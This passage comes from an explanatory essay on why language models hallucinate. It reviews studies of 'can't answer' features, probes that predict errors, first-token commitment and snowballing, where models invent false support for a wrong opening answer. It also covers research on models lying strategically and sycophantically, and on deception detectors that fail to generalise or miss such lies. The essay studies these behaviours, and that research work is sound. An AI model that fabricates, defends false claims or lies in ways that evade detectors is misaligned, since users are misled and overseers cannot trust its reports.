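Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the model that is easier to interpret. It approximates the same computation with 30 million features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as sport or the city of Dallas. For a given question, the researchers trace which features raise or lower which others to produce the next token. The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so they check it by raising or lowering features in the original model and observing how the answer changes.

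One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no facts about anyone by that name. When the researchers gave it a sentence to complete without chat formatting, it filled in pickleball. It instead responded to a user's question in a chat with an apology that it could not find a definitive record of such a sports figure.

Two opposing groups of features influence the first word of that apology. Features for sport raise the probability of the names of sports. A second group, which Lindsey and colleagues labelled "can't answer", raises the probability of an apology and has the stronger effect. The researchers call this second group a default because features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant switch it on. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it, and these also seem to be active whenever a name appears. If the question is about Michael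 Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress both the "can't answer" group and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The arrangement can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model declined to answer. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the default "can't answer", so the model produced a plausible title.

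Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly:

| Question | Normal answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Raise "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Raise "unknown name" | Does not decline |
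| A paper by Batson | Declines | Raise "known answer" | Fabricates an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | A paper by others | Lower "known answer" | Eventually declines |

The change in the third row did not have the expected effect. The other changes worked, but only with pushes much larger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are the successes. The evidence for this mechanism is good, but it covers only a few names in one model.

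The grep answer looks like the Karpathy misfire. Grep is presumably about as familiar to a model as Michael Jordan, so its name could switch off the default whether or not the option exists. This is a guess, because the study traced people's names, not commands.

### Similar features in other models

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found related features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and gave each direction $j$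 the score

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where the two terms are the shares of unknown and known entities on which the direction is active. To avoid picking a direction that worked only for songs, say, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. It is active on "Michael Joordan", on the film "20 Angry Men" and on the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Another direction, which they chose in the mirror-image way, is active on the real versions.

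The dictionary came from the base model, before any chat training. Even so, the directions affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues steered it by adding a multiple of a direction $d$ to its activations $x$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d .$$

Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from only some. Altering the model so that it could no longer write anything in that direction made it decline far less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced declining only slightly. Chat training seems to have taught the model to say "I don't know" using a distinction the base model already made. This fits the statistical account well, because a base model can separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones and still guess about both if guessing helps it predict the text.

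The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall. Some attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, retrieve facts about a name. These heads give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction lowered that weight even for known names.

The researchers used values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, which made the addition about twice the size of the activations. Steering this strongly has side effects. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the chat model answered Berlin without steering, declined to answer at $\alpha = 200$, and produced a new fabrication at $\alpha = 500$, that Barnhorst was a professional soccer player.

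Some models do not decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, which answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. Every question it declined was about something later than its training data, and nearly all such questions mention a year. On the 296 questions that were not about later events, it gave 156 wrong answers and never declined. When asked who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger), for example, it confidently named someone else. In this model, a recent date seems to trigger declining more than an unfamiliar subject does. Kazei describes fabrication as the model's ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing.

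Kazei could push Qwen's activations in a direction that made every answer begin like a refusal, but the model went on to decline in only about a third of cases and otherwise returned to giving an answer. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into fabrications but left correct answers intact, so the direction appears to control how an answer opens rather than which facts the model can retrieve.

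### Predicting errors with probes

A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. The researcher records the activations $h$ for many questions, often just before the first token of the answer, and marks each answer right or wrong. A common choice of probe then estimates

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The language model itself does not change. If the probe predicts errors on new questions, the activations carry information about whether the answer is right, but the model may make no use of it.

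Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues argued that language models "mostly know what they know", and a year later Azaria and Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to Kazei, the probes in later studies were typically right 80–90% of the time. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues studied four versions of the Mistral 7B and Llama 2 models on ten datasets and found that the signal was concentrated in the tokens that state the exact answer, as VentureBeat's *Study finds LLMs can identify their own mistakes* reported. In the grep reply, those tokens would be "sort=date".

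But a probe can score well without detecting whether the model knows the answer. Models get more questions wrong when the subject is obscure or recent, so a classifier that sees only the question can predict many of the errors. Kazei compared probes with four such classifiers, which used the question's words, length, year and subject. On the 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best classifier, a difference that could be due to chance. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on two standard sets of trivia questions, the probe's advantage was 21 to 25 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar training. That training could explain the difference, but three small models are too few to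 establish that it does.

A useful error detector would also have to work on subjects it was not trained on, and results on this conflict. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on one dataset generally failed on others, and most pairs of probes pointed in "near-orthogonal" directions. The paper uses that term loosely, since its cutoff is a cosine similarity of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, probes trained on simple factual statements did better on the multiple-choice exam MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

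Part of the conflict may arise because researchers examine different layers of the model. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that, from the fourth layer onwards, were nearly perfect on simple statements. On versions of the statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always classed true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. The early probes had evidently learned something that usually accompanies truth in plain sentences, which testing on plain sentences alone would not have revealed.

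A probe's training examples matter too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. So a general truth direction exists, but a probe trained on narrow data can miss it. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

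A model could in principle avoid some errors, because it gives the right answer when asked differently. *HACK* (2025) studied these errors and found that probes trained under one style of prompt performed within 5% of their usual level under others. A fabrication built from real associations may be harder to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the result is true. If that is right, a probe should score the Karpathy answer much like a correct one, because the model drew on real facts about Karpathy's field and a real paper.

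### Whether the model knows it is guessing

In his post on shameless guesses, Scott Alexander compares models to pupils in an exam. He also claims that a model knows its answer is probably wrong while it is hallucinating, and cites as evidence that researchers see it activate features related to deception. He made a similar argument earlier in Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI*, based on *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023).

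Zou and colleagues gave a model true statements, told it to be either honest or dishonest, and extracted the direction that best separated the two conditions. On new examples, this direction distinguished the conditions more than 90% of the time. They turned it into a lie detector by adding up its readings from 20 middle layers at each token. On hallucination, they write only that they have observed the detector identifying deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements, and they do not say how often. Alexander summarized this as the honesty pattern going down "whenever" models hallucinate, which is a much stronger claim.

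The detector also responds to things that are not lies. It flagged phrases in which the model was only discussing the consequences of lying, and it showed a slight signal when a model playing a student truthfully reported a grade of D-. Zou and colleagues found that the model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, and took this as a sign of potential dishonesty. But uncertainty alone can also produce a nearly even split. If the detector responds to uncertainty, it would respond to many hallucinations that involve no deception.

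Later work gives more reason to distrust the label. DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, found that features automatically labelled "deception" were rarely active when models lied strategically, and that steering more than 100 of them did not stop the lying. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found many separate directions that carry information about deception, from 20 in one small model to nearly 100 in larger ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, which they need to evaluate deception detectors.

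*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false. The researchers test for this by asking a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and checking whether the answers contradict each other. Most fabrications would not count as lies by this test, because the model produces them even when asked neutrally. Alexander more or less accepts this point. The post was originally titled "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked Alexander out of calling fabrications lies, since the model has no better answer to hide. Alexander still claims that the model knows its answer is unlikely to be right.

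Ferrando and colleagues found better evidence for that claim than the deception features. They took questions that a Gemma chat model had answered and looked for directions in its activations that differed between right and wrong answers. One of these directions is active in ordinary text on passages about unknown or undisclosed information. Using it to pick the wrong answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong would succeed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So before some fabrications, the activations contain a sign that information is missing, but the model answers anyway.

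The SimpleQA results also suggest this. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but apparently on only about 10% of the additional questions it answered when told to guess. Whatever it used to decide when to decline worked fairly well, but an instruction was enough to override it.

Still, a model may not be able to report a signal that researchers can read. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for entities it knew nothing about. Adding the "known" direction for unknown entities, or the "unknown" direction for known ones, changed the answer only modestly. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about people. Brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when a person endorses both equally, and we would not say that this person knows which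 memory is false.

Someone, apparently Alexander, replied in the same discussion that answering and guessing differ only in degree. A person might be 99.99999% sure that Paris is the capital of France and 10% sure of an exam answer. That seems right as an account of belief, but it leaves open whether a model can access its own degree of confidence.

Larger models may have better access to their internal signals. When Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they had just lied, Qwen3-235B separated its lies from its true statements almost perfectly, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B ranged from chance to fairly good, depending on the type of lie and the wording. But models generally did better when asked whether another AI in a transcript had lied, which suggests that they were judging the text more than inspecting themselves. Most of the lies also contradicted something the model had stated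 correctly elsewhere, which fabrications rarely do.

"Knowingly guessing" is therefore a fair description of some fabrications, such as the answers GPT-5-mini gave only because it was told to guess. It fits the Karpathy answer badly, because the model's familiarity with the name suppressed the features that are normally active when it lacks knowledge. If the model produces "grep --sort=date" in the same way, it may have little internal sign that it is guessing.

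## How the first words settle which answer is given

In the grep example, an answer that opens with "Use" is unlikely to state that no such option exists, because sentences that begin that way rarely do. Similarly, measurements on real models show that at most steps the model has almost no choice of next token, and a small number of tokens determine the course of the answer.

### Most tokens are nearly forced

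Researchers usually measure how open a choice is by its entropy. If the possible next tokens at step $t$ have probabilities $p_{t,1}, p_{t,2}, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j} .$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 for a fair coin toss. The opening of the grep answer, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.90. If the model reads "date" as two tokens, "da" and "te", the second has an entropy close to zero.

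Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, generated while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss. The most predictable tokens were mainly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. The least predictable included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which set the direction of an argument and which the paper calls forking tokens. Lowering the temperature at these tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere, while raising it elsewhere could make the model produce nonsense.

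A choice between tokens can have high entropy without affecting the answer. If "Use" and "Try" were equally likely, the entropy would be high, but the user would get the same false command either way. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had earlier defined a forking token as one whose replacement by another likely token leads to a different outcome. At each token of a GPT-3.5 answer, they substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish each version 30 times. This used about a million tokens per answer, so they limited the study to 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

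A model was asked to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972, who is Robin Tunney. For more than thirty tokens, Tunney was the most common final answer among the continuations. Then the model generated "Mia", and the continuations converged on Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The model went on to credit Sara with a film she was not in. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such sudden change in 32% of the answers to questions of this type. The share was 63% when the task was to join the last letters of several names, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips. In most answers without a sudden change, the continuations led to the same result throughout. Some sudden changes occurred in unexpected places, such as at an opening bracket.

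### The commitment step

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) call the point where the model produces the answer itself the commitment step, because the token it picks there fixes which answer the user gets. When a chat model answers a factual question in a word or two, this is the first token. In "The capital of France is Paris", it is "Paris". Longer replies can have several commitment steps. In one of their examples, an early token settled that the reply would be about Britain, and a later one settled on a person called Nicola. The grep answer arguably has two as well, because "Use" fixes that the user will get a command and "sort=date" fixes which one.

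Uncertainty is concentrated at the first token and mostly gone afterwards. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, measured entropy through the short answers that Llama-3.1 8B gave to trivia questions. Entropy peaked at the first token and then dropped sharply. The first token's entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse.

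*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports the same result for longer texts, using replies from four Llama 2 and Mistral models in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. If we took one token that begins a hallucinated passage and one from ordinary text, and guessed that the token with the higher entropy was the hallucinated one, we would be right nearly 80% of the time. With later tokens from the same passages, we would do only slightly better than chance. So a model's probabilities may reflect some uncertainty at "sort", but by the time it is explaining what the option does, they look much like those for a correct explanation.

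### Right answers that lose at the first token

A wrong first token does not mean that the model gave the right answer no chance. The same answer can have several spellings that begin with different tokens, and its probability is then divided among them. Yeom and colleagues add the parts together. If $S$ is the set of first tokens of all the accepted spellings of the right answer, its total probability at step $t$ is

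$$P_{\text{mass}}(t) = \sum_{v \in S} p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) .$$

In the paper's main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" (presumably for "Cathedral") 0.131. These add up to 0.49, although the paper gives a total of 0.501, perhaps because it includes rarer spellings. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so it chose "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", at 0.312, even though the tokens that begin the right answer were more probable in total. Sampling would have begun a right answer about half the time.

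Yeom and colleagues asked each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short questions. The models ranged from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A wrong answer counted as a commitment failure if the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 at the commitment step. Depending on the model, 16% to 47% of wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family, and each percentage is a share of that model's wrong answers.

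| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token wrong | First token fits the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16.5% | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 40.7% | 6.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 15.7% | 3.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47.0% | 10.2% | 36.8% |

The last column contains about 80% of the commitment failures, and it is doubtful that these show any knowledge of the right answer. Suppose the answer is Adam Smith and the model produces "Adam Levine". A model that was always going to name Levine would also give "Adam" a high probability, and the method would count that probability toward Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. In the two largest models, most of these answers matched an accepted spelling for two tokens before going wrong, and the models produced the second token with almost no uncertainty. This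 looks more like completing a familiar phrase about something else than having the right answer and losing it.

The scoring may also inflate the figures. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched one on a list of accepted spellings, and Llama-3.1-70B got 44.7% right. Sok and colleagues tested the same model on the same two collections of questions, with another language model as the judge, and it got 90.9% right on one and 53.9% on the other. The prompts and the selection of questions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that exact matching rejected many correct answers. When the model gave a correct answer in an unlisted form, it would often have assigned a high probability to the right first token, so the answer would count as a commitment failure.

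The remaining answers, 3–10% of the total, had a first token that was actually wrong. In the two largest chat models, nearly all the right answer's probability was on one spelling, and the wrong token typically had about one and a half times as much, so the Saint Basil example is not typical of these cases. Choosing the answer with the highest total probability, instead of the most probable single token, would have corrected only about 2% of them. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.5 seems to have partial knowledge at best, although the paper's subtitle describes larger models as misfiring "despite knowing the answer".

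The paper's two results for full-sentence replies are hard to reconcile. The main text reports that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step even when the model went on to give a wrong one, but an appendix reports a probability near zero.

### Changing the first token

If the first token settles the answer, changing it should change the answer. Sok and colleagues tested this on 16 open models by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model finish. They excluded questions where that token was the whole answer. The supplied token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of 4,628 errors and made 5.5% of previously correct answers wrong. A random first token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points across the models, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered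 it in the Llama models they checked.

The first token can give the answer away. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer and whose right openings were not among the model's own likely candidates. In separate trials, they gave each question its own right opening and its partner's, which was wrong for it. The model had originally given the two openings similar probabilities.

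Llama-3.1 8B changed its original answer 74% of the time when given the right opening and 78% when given the wrong one. The wrong opening almost never led to a correct answer, but it usually led to one of the expected type, such as another city. So on these questions the model built its answer on whatever opening it was given. This may not hold for facts the model reliably gets right, because its original answers were wrong on nearly all the questions where both openings changed the answer.

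In 60–67% of cases, depending on the model, the continuation had lower entropy after the right opening than after the wrong one, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the corrections therefore seem to draw on knowledge that the model had but did not use. However, the model could rarely find the right opening unaided. When Llama-3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and kept the most confident continuation, it gained little, because it was usually most confident after its own wrong opening.

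The grep answer would probably change in the same way. If a developer made the reply begin with "There is no", the model would very likely write that the option does not exist. But with the same opening, it might also write this about an option that grep does have.

### Why chat training sharpens the choice

Chat models have far fewer likely openings than base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. For an answer of $N$ tokens it is

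$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right),$$

where $H_t$ is the average entropy at step $t$ over many sampled answers. An even choice among four tokens at every step gives a branching factor of 4. In the Llama models they studied, chat training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of the answer. A value of 1.2 is what one token at 95.5% and another at 4.5% would give. With so little choice left, changing the temperature makes much less difference.

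Part of the explanation is that a chat model only has to answer the question, whereas a base model has to allow for other continuations. Yang and colleagues suggest that chat training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few likely continuations. They found that giving a base model a short chat-style opening narrowed its choices in much the same way. Both kinds of model also tend to have fewer likely continuations as the answer goes on, whatever the task.

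Sharpening helps when the favoured answer is right but makes errors more confident when it is wrong. Yeom and colleagues examined commitment failures, in which a model's first token is wrong even though the right answer had substantial probability. In these cases, the wrong token's average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen chat models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama ones, but stayed around 0.3 in base models of every size. Chat training did not clearly make commitment failures more common. They made up 40–42% of wrong answers in the largest base models and 41–47% in the chat versions.

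In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that models can be confidently wrong about things they know. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then asked the same question in a different setting, for example after the user had said they were working on a big school project and found some of it hard to understand. Some reliably right answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

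Simhi and colleagues measured certainty partly by the probability of the answer's first token. With the school-project prompt, this probability was at least 0.5 in about a fifth of the errors made by the base model Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in about a fifth of those made by its chat version. The confident errors tended to recur on the same questions, which suggests they were not just noise. The researchers compared the school-project prompt with one about two students taking a test. Of the trivia questions on which the base model made a confident error under at least one prompt, 28% had one under both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

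The test prompt is less convincing than the school-project one. It describes Alice as the smarter student and has the model answer as Bob, who only needs to pass, so a wrong answer might be good role-play. The study also used only open models of at most 27 billion parameters. Still, six right answers are much better evidence of knowledge than a first-token probability of 0.2. If a small change in the prompt can make a model answer wrongly with little sign of uncertainty, despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, the first token's probability is an unreliable measure of that knowledge.

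### Sampling the same question twenty times

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for the point where true and false answers to the same question diverge. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were true and at least two were false. The model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with Naypyidaw, the correct answer, three times and with Yangon, the former capital, 17 times. For a prompt that began "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", Akarlar classed ten completions as correct and ten as false.

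The true and false runs started from the same prompt, so their probabilities for the first word were identical. In 23 of the 25 cases that Akarlar analysed, the probabilities differed sharply right after the first token, although the answers could have shared several words before separating. But only eight of the 22 prompts about invented people, places and theories produced both true and false answers. A supposed "Edict of Valstrom" got a fabricated account in 19 of 20 completions, so for that prompt the first words mostly determined which fabrication the user got.

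Akarlar used activation patching to test whether the outcome of a run could still change. In this method, a researcher copies some of a model's activations from one run into another, at the same layer and step, then lets the model continue with the words already generated still in its context. If the outcome changes more often than it would by chance, those activations have a causal effect on it.

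Akarlar patched each of the model's 28 layers in turn, just after the first token. Copying activations from a false run into a true one produced a false answer in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer and 68.5% on average across layers. Copying from a true run into a false one produced a true answer in at most 33.3% of trials, and 16.0% on average. Patching four steps in a row instead of one raised the correction rate at one layer from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a false answer is like a basin that the model enters more easily than it leaves.

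The numbers are too noisy to support much of this. Each percentage comes from only 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, and the headline figures are the best of 28 layers, with no statistical correction for testing so many. Patching in activations from a true answer to a different prompt gave a correction rate of 12.5%, and the difference from 33.3% falls just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.056$). Different parts of the paper give correction rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% for what appears to be the same setting, layer 20 at the first step.

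The asymmetry also has a simpler possible explanation. When Akarlar sampled fresh answers to the patched prompts without intervening, only 10.4% were true, and the rest were false or impossible to classify. If patching only disturbed the run, so that the model in effect answered afresh, most true answers would become false and few false answers would become true, which is roughly the pattern in the results. Akarlar tested for this when correcting false answers, by patching one false run with activations from another, but reports no matching test with two true runs.

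## How later words come to support a false start

After the model begins its answer to the grep question with "Use grep --sort=date", it has to continue. In manuals and forum replies, the sentence after a recommended option usually describes what the option does. Few texts recommend an option and then say that it does not exist, partly because writers who notice such a mistake delete it before publishing. A model that has learned to predict such text therefore gives a high probability to "This puts matches from the newest files first" and a low one to a retraction. It may then add an example command and a tip on reversing the order.

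If the user asks in a new chat whether GNU grep has a "--sort" option, the same model may well answer no, because the new context contains no earlier recommendation for the answer to support.

### Claims that a model rejects when asked separately

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested models for this behaviour. They put three sets of 500 yes/no questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and added Llama 2 70B for the version they presented at the ICML conference in 2024. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one given city to another. The right answer was "Yes" to every question about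 primes and "No" to every question in the other two sets. To back up a wrong answer, a model would therefore need to make a specific false claim about, for example, a factor, a senator or a flight.

GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and GPT-3.5's was 98.40% of the time, so both models usually answered before explaining. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is actually 9685). When Zhang and colleagues asked the model in a new session whether the factors from its explanation divide 9677, it answered that 13 does not.

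In response to one of the senator questions, GPT-4 said that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. Hale went to Bowdoin College, and GPT-4 gave Bowdoin as his alma mater when the researchers asked separately. Its original answer also said that Hale graduated from Bowdoin in 1827, but added that he "later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School". The added law school made the true fact about Bowdoin compatible with the answer's opening "Yes".

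The first figure in each table cell is the share of questions the model got wrong. The second is the share of those wrong answers whose supporting claim the model rejected in a new session.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8%, 36.9% | 74.8%, 92.5% | 49.6%, 86.7% |
| Senators | 30.6%, 68.6% | 87.0%, 74.3% | 53.0%, 97.0% |
| Flights | 82.0%, 96.6% | 88.4%, 94.3% | 97.4%, 97.3% |
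| Average | 60.1%, 67.4% | 83.4%, 87.0% | 66.7%, 93.7% |

(The 68.6% seems to be a slip, since the paper's own count, 98 of 153, comes to 64.1%.)

The error rates are less informative than they look because every question in a set has the same right answer. A coin toss would get half of these questions right, while GPT-4 got only 17% right. A model that is merely bad at arithmetic should not do worse than a coin toss, but a model that habitually gives the same answer can. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong. A model that calls nearly every number composite would produce that result, and would do very well on composite numbers, which the test did not include. Only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "No" is a sensible guess for a model that has not done the calculation.

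This weakens the experiment as a measure of ability but not as a demonstration of snowballing. If the opening "No" came from habit, the model had no factorisation when it produced the word, and it generated the false one afterwards to fit that answer.

The separate-session check has a similar but more serious weakness. It covered only claims from wrong answers, so the right reply was nearly always "No, that is false". A model that tended to reject any claim presented this way would seem to recognise its mistakes. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to ask about true factors and real flights as well. A general habit of rejecting claims cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 rejected only 37% of its false factors, and the reply that included "Bowdoin" gave more than a "No". But the 87% and 67% that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are probably best read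 as upper estimates of how often the models could recognise their errors.

### How much a model can work out in one step

Zhang and colleagues attribute the wrong openings partly to limits on what a model can compute in a single step. A transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, puts every token through the same fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of work to choose "Yes" after a hard question as after an easy one. Some problems need a chain of operations in which each depends on the one before, and the chain gets longer as the problem grows. For example, finding out whether flights connect city B to city E requires looking up where the flights from B go, then where the flights from those cities go, and so on. If the flight network is large enough, the chain will be too long for the layers.

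William Merrill, one of Zhang's co-authors, had made this precise with Ashish Sabharwal by proving that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one step. Roughly, these are problems a computer could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however large the input, if it could do a great deal of work in parallel in each round. Finding a route is not in that class unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Testing for primes probably isn't either, though the case is weaker. The limit applies only to a single step. A model that writes out the route leg by leg gets a new step for each token and can read its earlier results from the context.

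The theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit and, according to a footnote in the paper, applies only above a certain size. Nobody knows whether 14 cities is above that size. A large model could in principle memorise the roughly 2,100 primes in the range, and the senator questions don't need a long chain of operations. So the theorem makes wrong openings plausible, but it doesn't show that the models had to get these questions wrong.

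Changing the order of the answer gives better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and GPT-3.5's from 60.1% to 9.4%. Both models then got every senator question right, though the theorem gives no reason to expect those to be hard. As with the other questions, a model does better on these if it considers some candidates before committing to an answer. The grep question is probably similar, since a model that first listed grep's options would be less likely to open with a command.

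The prompt did not help Llama 2, whose average error rate stayed at 67%. Nearly all of GPT-4's few remaining errors contained a claim that it rejected when given that claim separately, because a mistake partway through the reasoning can snowball just as a wrong "Yes" can. When the researchers combined three questions into one, such as which of three states had ever had a senator from Princeton, error rates rose again to 57% for GPT-4 and 60% for GPT-3.5, even with the prompt. The models had often gone back to stating an answer first.

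Changes to decoding helped even less. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 lowered GPT-4's average error rate only from 83.4% to 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several partial answers going at once and picks the one with the highest overall probability at the end. This could select a correct answer with an unlikely opening if the explanation that followed was probable enough. They could run it only on Llama 2, with ten partial answers. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%, and the average did not change. Apparently, a fluent false explanation can be at least as probable as a true one.

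Zhang and colleagues suggest that models seldom retract a bad opening because of the text they are trained on. A person may revise a reply several times while drafting it, but only the final version ends up in the training data. In a few cases, they did see GPT-4 retract a mistake partway through an answer.

### False statements that need no support

If any false statement made later ones more likely, long answers should quickly become less accurate after the first error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write short biographies of 183 people, then changed a fact in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

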